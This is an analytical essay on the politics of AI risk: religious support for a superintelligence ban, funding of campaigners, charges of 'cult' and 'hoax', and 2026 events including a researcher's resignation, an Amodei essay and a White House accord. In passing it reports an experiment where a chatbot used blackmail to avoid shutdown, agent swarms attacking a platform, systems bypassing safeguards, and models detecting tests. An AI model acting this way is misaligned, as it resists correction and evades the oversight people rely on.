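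The pope's support doesn't prove that fear of AI is a substitute religion, though critics who already think so may feel that it does. The word "cult" is damaging mostly because it implies a contrast with ordinary religion. If a warning is suspect because religious people share it, then so are the Church's teaching on fair wages and the sermons of every minister who marched for civil rights. Few critics want to go that far, and Thiel can't do so consistently, because he wants Christians to resist a world state on religious grounds.

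Thiel's framework can accommodate a pope on either side of the debate over AI rules. In Solovyov's tale, the Antichrist summons a council and wins over most of the Catholic clergy by restoring the papacy to Rome, but the pope, Peter II, refuses and condemns him. A pope who opposed AI rules could be a hero like Peter II, while one who supports them could be among the many the Antichrist deceived.

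## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and its religious signatories

Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan friar who criticised Thiel's lectures in Rome, had signed a call to ban superintelligence five months before Thiel arrived. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, the day of the launch. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, organised the call and had by then been working with religious groups for more than a year.

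### What the signatories asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is one sentence long. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A short introduction lists the worries behind the call, starting with economic obsolescence and ending with extinction. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had left out the word "extinction", and the sentence that people sign in the *Statement* does not include it either.

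The one-sentence statement lacks details a treaty would need, such as who would impose the prohibition, whether it would apply in China, and how anyone would detect a violation. It also doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether a poll would be enough to show public buy-in or a vote would be needed. Stuart Russell, who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. That description is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition". It also omits the requirement for public buy-in, which would keep superintelligence prohibited if the public didn't want it, even if every scientist considered it safe.

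The statement's vagueness probably made it easier to sign. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the institute's own list of notable signatories, including former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The total has since passed 71,000, including 5,000 who signed through a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, reported the launch without hostility and told its readers that the signatories wanted a "global halt". The writer added the word "global", which doesn't appear in the statement.

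Most leaders of AI companies did not sign the statement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but none of the three companies' leaders. The exception among AI company leaders was Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai.

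### How churches came to the subject

Southern Baptists, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, had been writing about AI for years. Their Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released a statement of principles in 2019 with more than 70 signatories, which it describes as the first faith-based statement on AI ethics. In June 2023, the same month Andreessen called AI risk a Californian cult, delegates to the denomination's annual meeting in New Orleans adopted a resolution asking for "the utmost care and discernment". According to Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023), they objected to the idea that people's worth depends on what they can do, because they believe God gives people their worth. They also welcomed the technology's "unprecedented opportunities".

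Other denominations were milder still. Juicy Ecumenism's *AI* (2025) describes a 2024 report by Presbyterian officials that mostly discusses the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid a possible harm even before anyone has proved it. The church's website also has an infographic on how AI will "augment" its leaders. In the Brentwood Statement of June 2026, Southern Baptist leaders urged Christians to resist efficiency and convenience "at any cost" (Lifeway, 2026).

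The first of these texts predates ChatGPT by three years, which is evidence against the suspicion that AI safety campaigners introduced the whole subject to the churches. But these documents alone would have given a pastor little reason to demand a ban on superintelligence.

The letter that Moore and another evangelical minister, Samuel Rodriguez, sent to President Trump on 21 May 2025 came much closer. Moore had served on Trump's evangelical advisory board during the 2016 campaign, and Rodriguez had spoken at his first inauguration. The Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025) includes the full letter, in which they tell Trump that he leads the world "by Divine Providence" and ask him for an advisory council that includes people of faith. They want powerful tools that cure diseases, "but not autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

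The ministers also write that America must win the AI race and that they don't want AI to slow down. This is compatible with refusing to build superintelligence if the race is for better tools. But a government would find it hard to race for better tools while refusing superintelligence, because companies use the same chips and researchers for both. And if China built a superintelligence after America had declined to, America would have lost the race the ministers call essential. Their position needs an agreement with China, which they don't ask for.

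Moore went further in his October comment on the superintelligence statement. He repeated the letter's line about tools and machines almost word for word, then added that creating superintelligent machines would be "unacceptably dangerous and immoral".

The Future of Life Institute clearly helped with the evangelical leaders' letter to Trump. Perrigo notes in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the institute's representatives passed the letter to journalists. It was launched at a conference where Moore shared a panel with the institute's president, Max Tegmark. But Doug Clay, who leads the Assemblies of God and also signed, has a large church of his own and doesn't depend on a nonprofit for an audience.

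The campaigns that followed in Washington were about more immediate problems. On 24 November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit focused on AI safety, published a letter from faith leaders urging Congress not to override state AI laws. Chow (2025), in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*, counts 43 signatories and describes a network of clergy, academics and policy writers that meets weekly and is behind some of these efforts. Its members talked privately with the team behind Bannon's podcast and helped shape the final text of a Senate bill on AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners. A pastor in Texas told Chow he feared that lonely teenagers would confide in a chatbot and become lonelier.

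White evangelicals make up about a quarter of American voters, so members of Congress have reason to listen to them. But the network's clearest achievement concerns a bill on children and chatbots, and a senator could give these churches everything they asked for in it and still oppose any limit on superintelligence.

### The institute's grants and its talk of an "AI god"

The Future of Life Institute began this work because it believed that most of the world's people belong to a religion but almost none of the people making decisions about AI speak for them. Its *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* records a meeting of Christian and Muslim leaders in Abuja in November 2024 and one for 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi in July 2025. In September 2025 Benanti led a working group at the Vatican that included Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark. The group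 sent Pope Leo an appeal for moral red lines, including a prohibition on superintelligence. Benanti repeated the demand for a prohibition when he signed the statement in October.

Funding for religious projects followed. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges* offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000, and the institute lists sixteen winners. They include Islamic scholars across the Middle East and North Africa, a Reform Jewish project to inform rabbis, and a Catholic media organisation planning an event in Washington to unite Catholics against "inhuman powerful AI". Separately, the institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records $174,000 for a Latter-day Saint initiative. With the institute's support, AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* is preparing discussion guides for churches in Southern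 California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle.

Applicants for the main grants had to propose red lines that AI must not cross. The institute let each group choose its own, but an applicant who saw no need for any would not have received a grant. If many religious bodies publish red lines over the next few years, it will be partly because the institute paid them to think about the question. These grants can't explain the October signatures, because the institute did not plan to choose the winners until May 2026, though it had funded a few religious projects before.

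The sums are also small compared with what the other side spends. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) reports that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to a network of political committees that opposes state regulation. Like the campaigners, Anthropic has sought out religious leaders, holding its own meetings with them in 2026, according to Deseret News' *How should Christians think about AI* (2026). At a Christian gathering, a spiritual director who works at the company led a session on responding to AI with courage instead of fear.

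In its call for proposals, the institute also applies the religious label to technology leaders. It asks how believers should respond to those who want "to create an AI god", and what their traditions teach about handing decisions to machines that lack a soul. The Vatican had used similar language in January 2025, when it warned that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry, and that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seem to.

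In this version, it is the companies that follow a false religion. This is no better as evidence about AI than Andreessen's cult charge, but it gives a congregation a reason to care about the subject. Still, a secular nonprofit that writes about soulless machines is adopting its audience's language, which will not reassure critics who already think the movement is a religion.

### One ban and three reasons for it

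The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases where people accept the same rule without agreeing on why it is right. Most laws have support of this kind. Such agreement lets people work together despite questions they may never settle.

A pastor, a trade unionist and an AI researcher could all sign the October statement for different reasons. The pastor might think superintelligence would be an idol, the trade unionist might expect employers to use it to replace her members, and the researcher might believe nobody could control it. None of them needs a view on the others' reasons to sign.

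If someone invented a way to control superintelligence ten years later and nearly every expert agreed that it worked, the researcher would have no objection left. The trade unionist would be more worried than before, because employers would buy a controllable machine sooner than an uncontrollable one. The pastor would still consider it an idol, however well it behaved. If scientific consensus were the only condition, the ban would end, and the trade unionist and the pastor would feel cheated. Because the statement also requires public buy-in, they could still try to persuade the public to refuse.

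Conversely, if AI cured several cancers and voters became enthusiastic about it, the pastor and the trade unionist might fail to persuade the public, but the ban would hold for as long as scientists thought superintelligence unsafe. Because both conditions must be met before the ban is lifted, the pastor, the trade unionist and the scientists can each help prolong it, but none of them can end it alone.

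This makes the alliance good at opposing things but much worse at drafting a treaty. The researcher would want inspectors in every large data centre, but the trade unionist may represent the electricians who build them, and the pastor may be praying for America to beat China. Bannon has already shown how much the members' next steps can differ. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to test and approve powerful models before companies release them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That would be a national licence, which could allow superintelligence if it passed the tests and would need no agreement with other countries.

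### Company that costs something

Scientists who have spent years denying that they belong to a doomsday cult take a risk when they campaign with ministers who see divine providence at work in AI policy, because critics can quote the ministers against them. It is hard to know how many scientists declined to sign for this reason, since people who don't sign a statement seldom say why. Hinton, Bengio and Russell evidently thought the risk worth taking. In his comment on the statement, Jon Wolfsthal, a former official on the US National Security Council, asked people not to treat the subject as a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists".

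Believers who think superintelligence is demonic have a strong reason to stop it everywhere, but doing so would take the kind of authority that Thiel tells Christians to fear. The October statement avoids this conflict because it names no enforcer, but a treaty couldn't avoid it. Advocates who want these believers' support would do better to propose an agreement among sovereign states, with a right to leave, than an agency with its own police, though people who fear extinction would oppose that right.

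So far there is little sign that Thiel has frightened Christian campaigners away. Andrea Sparks, who co-founded a Texas group that works against online child exploitation, told Chow critically that Thiel's linking of regulation with the Antichrist "blew my mind", though she is only one person. Andreessen may have helped the campaigners more than Thiel has hurt them. In November 2025 he posted a meme that appeared to mock Pope Leo for a message about AI, and Chow found that many Christians dislike the way Silicon Valley borrows religious language for its own projects.

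Some signatories also agree to less than the statement suggests. Kim warned against racing to superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters", which would allow the work to continue once such parameters were in place. This is closer to Russell's reading than to that of Moore, who calls superintelligence itself immoral.

### The dispute over allies and tone

Nine months before the statement, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in Palladium, that the movement was bad at alliances. People who feared extinction first called their cause "AI safety", but others who worried about misinformation or biased algorithms took over the name for its prestige. The first group switched to "AI alignment" and lost that name too. Yudkowsky then proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism", which no other group took over, but hardly anyone in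 the movement wanted to use it.

Landau-Taylor thinks this keeps happening because the movement has no agreed programme. Some members want companies to meet safety benchmarks, while others think benchmarks only make dangerous systems look safe. Some want export controls to keep the West ahead of China, and others want a treaty with China. He argues that opportunists can easily use people who agree only that something must be done.

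In his account, AI companies have used them most. Campaigners persuaded technology entrepreneurs that superintelligence was possible and would be enormously powerful, and some of those entrepreneurs set out to build it. In 2013 he asked two leading figures, one of them then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, whether publicity might speed up the research. He recalls that both said it might, and that neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh that effect. He expects governments to react the same way, with American officials developing AI for the military if they come to believe it will decide humanity's future.

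The history is fairly damning, since early donors to Yudkowsky's institute also put early money into DeepMind. The prediction about governments is less certain. The United States spent a quarter of a century developing biological weapons, which fits Landau-Taylor's point, but it renounced them in 1969 and later joined the treaty against them. Officials can therefore learn that a technology is powerful and decide to give it up. The October statement addresses part of his complaint by giving the movement one demand, with conditions for ending it, but doesn't settle what to do about China.

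He also compares the movement with early Christianity, Marxism and the environmentalism of the 1970s. He says the leading thinkers in each avoided naming a date for the great transformation, while their followers expected it within their own lifetimes. Unlike many critics who make such comparisons, he adds that the pattern does not directly bear on whether the prediction is true. The pattern does suggest that careful warnings lose their qualifications as they spread.

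By the spring of 2026, campaigners were paying to spread their message. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that wants to stop superintelligence, had received just over 8,000 views on its own YouTube channel since the start of 2025, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with an established creator brought 1.6 million views. The Future of Life Institute had funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

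Many of the resulting videos are mild. Some explain how researchers measure AI's progress, and Janet Oganah, a TikTok creator whose audience is mostly women, talks mainly about work. Others are much more alarming, such as a ControlAI collaboration titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who runs a channel about AI safety, made a video about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, after which it drew ten million viewers.

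Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the research nonprofit Palisade, makes the case for plain warnings. He found that the field's vocabulary meant nothing to strangers, so in bars and airports he began to tell them, "I think we might all die." They usually wanted to hear more. (Ladish grew up as a Seventh-day Adventist, in a church that emerged from a failed prediction of Christ's return in 1844. Critics could make a good deal of that, though he is no longer religious.)

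People who show curiosity in a bar don't necessarily agree, and marketing research for the movement suggests that the public worries less about extinction than about jobs. But there is a better argument for plain speaking than Ladish's anecdotes. A voter who fears for her job will reasonably ask for retraining or a tax on automation, but she has no obvious reason to want inspectors counting chips in another country. The case for a worldwide ban on training rests largely on the fear that people could lose control of the resulting AI, and campaigners who leave that out may win supporters for a different policy. If those supporters later find out what the campaigners believe, the charge of a hidden creed will be more convincing.

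Not every video has to mention extinction. Oganah can honestly talk about jobs because her audience is concerned about them. Spartz's title is more troubling because a viewer who reads only the title may think a chatbot has killed someone. Spartz was choosing the word that drew the most clicks, whereas Ladish was telling people what he believed.

Supporters of broad alliances can cite the November 2026 elections. Gage reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, although Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) caution in *AISN #85* that AI's effect on congressional races is unclear. Allies with ordinary grievances can evidently win votes. But a company blocked in one county can build in another, and a treaty would have to cover both.

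### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

The same newsletter described a quarrel inside the AI safety movement between those who wanted to press every developer to stop and those who wanted to keep the most responsible developer in the lead. For years, many had thought that developer was Anthropic. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about.

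The signatories are an even stranger group than the one from October. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, signed, as did Steven Pinker, who finds most such scenarios preposterous. Émile Torres signed as an "anti-TESCREAL activist", alongside several people the acronym describes. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos, also signed. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said the members "disagree on almost everything". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counts more than 1,000 of them by 24 November.

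The wording allows people with opposing views to sign. The first sentence says that "Anthropic warns" that self-improving AI could escape human control, so Pinker can sign without believing the warning. He only has to think that a company issuing it should not be racing ahead. Another sentence accuses Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation". An accelerationist can take this to mean that Anthropic wanted too many rules, while the Center for AI Safety complains that the company lobbied to weaken safety bills.

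The October signatories supported the same remedy for different reasons. The November signatories shared an opponent, but their statement only rejected Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good" and proposed nothing a government could enact. Soares would presumably want a treaty next, while Verdon would want more companies building AI faster.

The phrase about the greater good recalls Kathleen Stock's charge against effective altruists. Some of the people whom critics call a cult were making a similar charge against a company that grew out of their own circle. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the result as an acrimonious split between the company and the movement that helped create it. Anthropic had said earlier in the year that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The extra scrutiny did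 not deter investors, who bought more than $81 billion of its shares the next day.

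## The Trump administration and the AI warnings of September 2026

An Anthropic researcher resigned ten weeks before the company's shares began trading and told the public that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives. Over the next three weeks, the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower AI development, President Trump called the danger a hoax, and 20 governments asked for an international oversight body. Trump then signed a safety commitment with the executives he had just attacked. Some commentators used the word "cult", but Trump and his allies mostly accused people of lying.

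### From a resignation to the White House

News of Jacob Coxon's resignation broke on 9 September 2026. He had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. According to Kanchwala's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI without enough caution and argued that safety decisions should not stay inside the companies. His posts reached 100 million people, according to the Associated Press story that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

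Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Alignment science is research on making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

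Amodei's plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Only the last step resembles a treaty, and Amodei did not want a halt. He wrote that the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them.

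Elon Musk answered, "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed but said that pacing did not mean stopping. Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) treated these replies as a sign that a global slowdown was gaining support.

(Amodei is an unlikely prophet. In January he had complained that the doom talk of 2023 and 2024 often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September he described OpenAI's agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed its own members for the group, so the closest thing to a cult in his essay consists of software.)

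Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a burst of posts on his social network. He called the claim that AI "is going to take over the World" a hoax and named himself the nation's "Hoax Buster", according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). *Trump Claims the Only AI “Guardrail” Needed Is Himself* (Walker, 2026) reports that he also called people who warn of AI's harms "treasonous" and "traitors". Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He then phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

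A week later, on 21 September, a group of presidents and prime ministers published the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It launched with 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders wanted to explore an international institution, and they wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around safeguards and broken into real computers. The text on the Finnish president's website does not mention extinction. The United States did not join. In *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*, Hallas (2026) noted that the request resembled Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global body.

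On Tuesday 29 September, Trump received the companies at the White House and signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor to check whether they worked, and a board committee at each company to read the auditor's reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a sentence allowing that governments might one day make these steps law.

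Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports, "almost like a constitution". Unlike a constitution, which courts can enforce, the accord is unenforceable. Amodei said at the same event that the risks were very real and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

### "Hoax" and "cult" are incompatible charges

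A hoaxer knows the story is false and a cult member sincerely believes it, so nobody can be both about the same claim at once, and evidence for one charge usually counts against the other. A third charge, that rich donors have built a network to spread the warnings, is compatible with either.

| Charge | What it implies about people who warn | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Hoax | They know the danger isn't real | Private messages in which they admit it |
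| Funded network | Donors decide which warnings the public hears | Grants that depended on reaching an alarming conclusion |
| Cult | They believe in the danger because of devotion and group pressure | Leaders who punish doubt, and members who can't leave freely |

The events of September do not fit the hoax charge well. If the warnings were a sales pitch, Anthropic's own expert would hardly have announced, shortly before a share sale, that the company had no plan for the danger. Coxon's central claim was that AI developers sincerely think their own technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, added that week that pacing would not be enough, because models increasingly notice when people are testing them. *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes him saying that it "breaks my heart" to give up the future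 he had worked for. People can fake such regret, but it would be a strange way to promote an employer's product.

None of this counts against the cult charge, because someone who already thinks Anthropic's staff are deluded can take Hubinger's reply as proof that they are deeply deluded. Testing the charge requires looking at why the staff believe what they do. Amodei gives two reasons, a faster rate of research and an attack that outsiders have investigated, and neither requires faith. His forecast of what a swarm could do in 6 to 12 months is much more speculative, but readers will be able to check it fairly soon.

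*The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026), an editorial on the conservative opinion site Issues & Insights, appeared three days before Trump's posts, so its use of the religious label did not repeat his. It puts Coxon in a line of failed prophets that includes the biologist Paul Ehrlich, President Jimmy Carter and Greta Thunberg. Despite the headline, its opening is about failed predictions, not how a cult behaves.

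The editors also make some of these warnings sound more like prophecies by leaving out conditions and attributions. Ehrlich did predict mass starvation in the 1970s and was badly wrong. But Carter said in 1977 that the world could use up its proven oil reserves by the end of the next decade if demand kept rising by 5 percent a year, and the editors omit the condition. Thunberg was passing on an article about a scientist's warning. The editors treat Coxon the same way, opening with the flat statement that "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", though they later quote his actual sentence, in which he reports what AI developers believe.

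The Blaze, another conservative outlet, published Wilcox's *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (2026) on 24 November, the week after Anthropic's share sale. The headline accuses Anthropic's creators of both cultishness and opportunism. The article, however, describes a years-long campaign to amplify fear of AI and rig the industry's rules in Anthropic's favour, for example by casting suspicion on rival models that anyone can download. It portrays the people behind this campaign as calculating rather than devout. An editor may have written the headline, but readers will take away both ideas and may not notice that they conflict.

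A critic can consistently accuse AI governance advocates of both cultishness and scheming by applying the charges to different people, with cynics at the top and believers below. This is roughly Andreessen's account of Baptists and bootleggers. But the critic must then say who belongs in which group, and Wilcox's headline calls the company's creators cultish while his article accuses the company of scheming.

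*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump wondered why chief executives would ask for regulations that could cripple their own companies. The simplest answer is that they think the danger is real, which weakens his case. His ally David Sacks says instead that the regulations would help those companies, but he and Trump can't both be right about the same rules.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

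Sacks, an investor and podcast host, advised the White House on AI until recently. His phrase recalls President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex" of generals and arms makers. Sacks uses it for a well-funded network that he says includes former Biden officials. In September he and his co-hosts suggested that the wave of warnings was a "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the coming elections and to competition from freely available AI models. Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation.

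Part of this is easily verified. Moskovitz and Tallinn, early investors in Anthropic, do fund AI safety work, and Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Open Philanthropy. Several of President Biden's AI officials went to Anthropic, including Ben Buchanan, who had advised the White House on AI; Tarun Chhabra, who had run technology policy at the National Security Council; and Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute. Hiring such people gives a company contacts and an understanding of how officials think, which smaller rivals can't easily get.

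These facts show that donors with a financial interest fund a good deal of advocacy and that government and industry exchange staff. They don't show that the donors invented the danger. The other side has similar ties. Andreessen has made political donations, and Krishnan moved from Andreessen's firm to the White House. If such ties were enough to discredit a position, they would discredit both sides' positions.

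The network is also poorly suited to its supposed purpose of enriching Anthropic's early investors. Open Philanthropy has given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, which published a statement calling Anthropic unsafe the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. People coordinating to enrich those investors would surely have delayed the statement. The theory also can't easily explain why the leaders of Kenya, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call, since they don't depend on grants from Moskovitz.

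Messages between Coxon and a campaign group about the timing of his announcement would support the word "orchestrated". But people who resign in public often get help with publicity, and such messages would not be evidence of whether he was right. The agreement of Hubinger, who still worked at the company, is better evidence on that point.

Sacks made a better argument when he addressed Amodei and Altman directly. He wrote that they lead the field, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them. He said slowing down would earn them goodwill, and that otherwise everyone would know this was "another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend the rules in their own favour, or "an election-season psyop".

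This is a fair test of how much the companies are willing to give up, but it leaves out a common situation. If Amodei sincerely fears the next generation of models but expects Google or a Chinese company to build it anyway, slowing down alone would lose him the lead without making anyone much safer. He would ask for a rule that bound everyone, which Sacks would count as proof of bad faith. A cynical chief executive might ask for the same rule, so the request doesn't show whether Amodei is sincere. The sacrifices a company makes on its own are more informative. Anthropic's one unilateral promise in the essay was to let evaluators in, which has some value but doesn't slow anything down by itself.

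Sacks, by then a former adviser, also told the companies in a post to agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Competition law makes agreements between rivals risky, and his post would give the companies no protection in court. Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination would need government support because of competition law.

Vice President JD Vance similarly said that people who are building Frankenstein's monster should stop rather than ask the government for regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Trump, who by mid-September was saying that the danger was invented. Vance and Sacks were saying that if the danger was real, the companies should deal with it themselves. Vance and Sacks could hold their position without questioning anyone's honesty or sanity, and the White House accord is closer to it than to Trump's.

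Distrust of Amodei's motives can also lead to the opposite policy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He grants for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but concludes that an industry in that position shouldn't police itself. Barack Obama, whom Thiel later accused in Nashville of exploiting the issue, also wrote that voluntary standards set by a few companies would not be enough.

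### American policy before the hoax posts

The United States had rejected global governance of AI a year before Trump's posts, so his post of 14 September 2026 can't have caused that policy. In February 2025 it declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that his government "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. He repeated the objection in milder words at the Security Council in September 2026.

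The older language is harder to rule out as an influence on policy. Andreessen had called AI risk a cult in 2023, and people who shared his outlook joined the administration in January 2025. They may have brought the idea that warnings about AI come from cranks, and it may have shaped the policy from the start. The dates fit this explanation but don't favor it over others.

Rivalry with China is one of those other explanations. Trump wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that whoever wins AI wins. Someone who believes this has a reason to refuse a slowdown even if every warning about AI is accurate. Economic growth is another explanation. Rugaber and colleagues report that spending on data centres had sped up the economy and lifted the stock market, and Trump praised the executives for developing a technology that he said would produce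 "unbelievable growth". Basu also points to Trump's taste for physical monuments, such as chip factories and power plants, and thinks the September posts show that he had come to regard the AI boom as his own achievement.

Trump's general attitude to international bodies also matters. On his first day back in office in 2025, he ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. The WHO decision had nothing to do with AI or theories about the end of the world. An observer who knew about these withdrawals but not about the "doomer" label would have predicted that Trump would reject an international AI agency.

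His administration has also acted as if advanced AI were dangerous. Earlier in 2026 it forced Anthropic's latest models offline under export controls, over the company's objections, according to Capacity. President Macron of France welcomed the sign that American officials recognised the danger, but he called the move "strictly nationalist". That phrase probably describes the policy as a whole. Officials would have had little reason to pull the models if they thought the danger was a hoax. A desire to keep a powerful technology out of foreign hands would explain both that decision and their refusal to share control of the technology with the UN.

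Other countries' behaviour supports the same conclusion. China did not sign the September call, and Chinese officials do not describe AI safety advocates as a Californian cult. Britain and France wanted international rules but had not signed the call when it launched. Governments that had doubts mostly worried about access. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, found that Pakistan backed a slower pace but warned that it "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president had no such reservation and said that a UN convention on AI was long overdue.

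The label may still have helped Trump defend a policy he had chosen for other reasons. He had already used "hoax" to describe climate change and the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, among other things, so his supporters understood the word to mean that an elite was lying and that they could ignore the details.

Even as a defence, it only partly worked. Mike Rogers, a Republican running for the Senate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development of AI", and Senator Susan Collins of Maine asked for a balance between AI's promise and its risks. A political committee that Trump funds was attacking a Democrat in Colorado for supporting data centres. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, thought the strangest sight of the week was Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders urging a slowdown together. Elections were seven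 weeks away and most voters were worried about AI, so these Republicans had a reason to ignore the president whatever they thought of the science.

### What moved anyway

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, which Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also introduced a ban. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans on 30 November for an agreement he calls the Manchester Compact.

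| Initiative | What it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for what models do to third parties | Discussion draft |
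| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and its listed precursors, and a pause in advanced development | Introduced in September |
| Manchester Compact | International principles on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks | Planned for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 |

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and parts of it closely resemble proposals that Trump had dismissed in his posts. Amodei wanted evaluators inside companies and limits on the rate of progress. The draft provides for the evaluators and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has since asked for more, including a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months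 to start, and Trump could veto any of these bills if Congress passed it.

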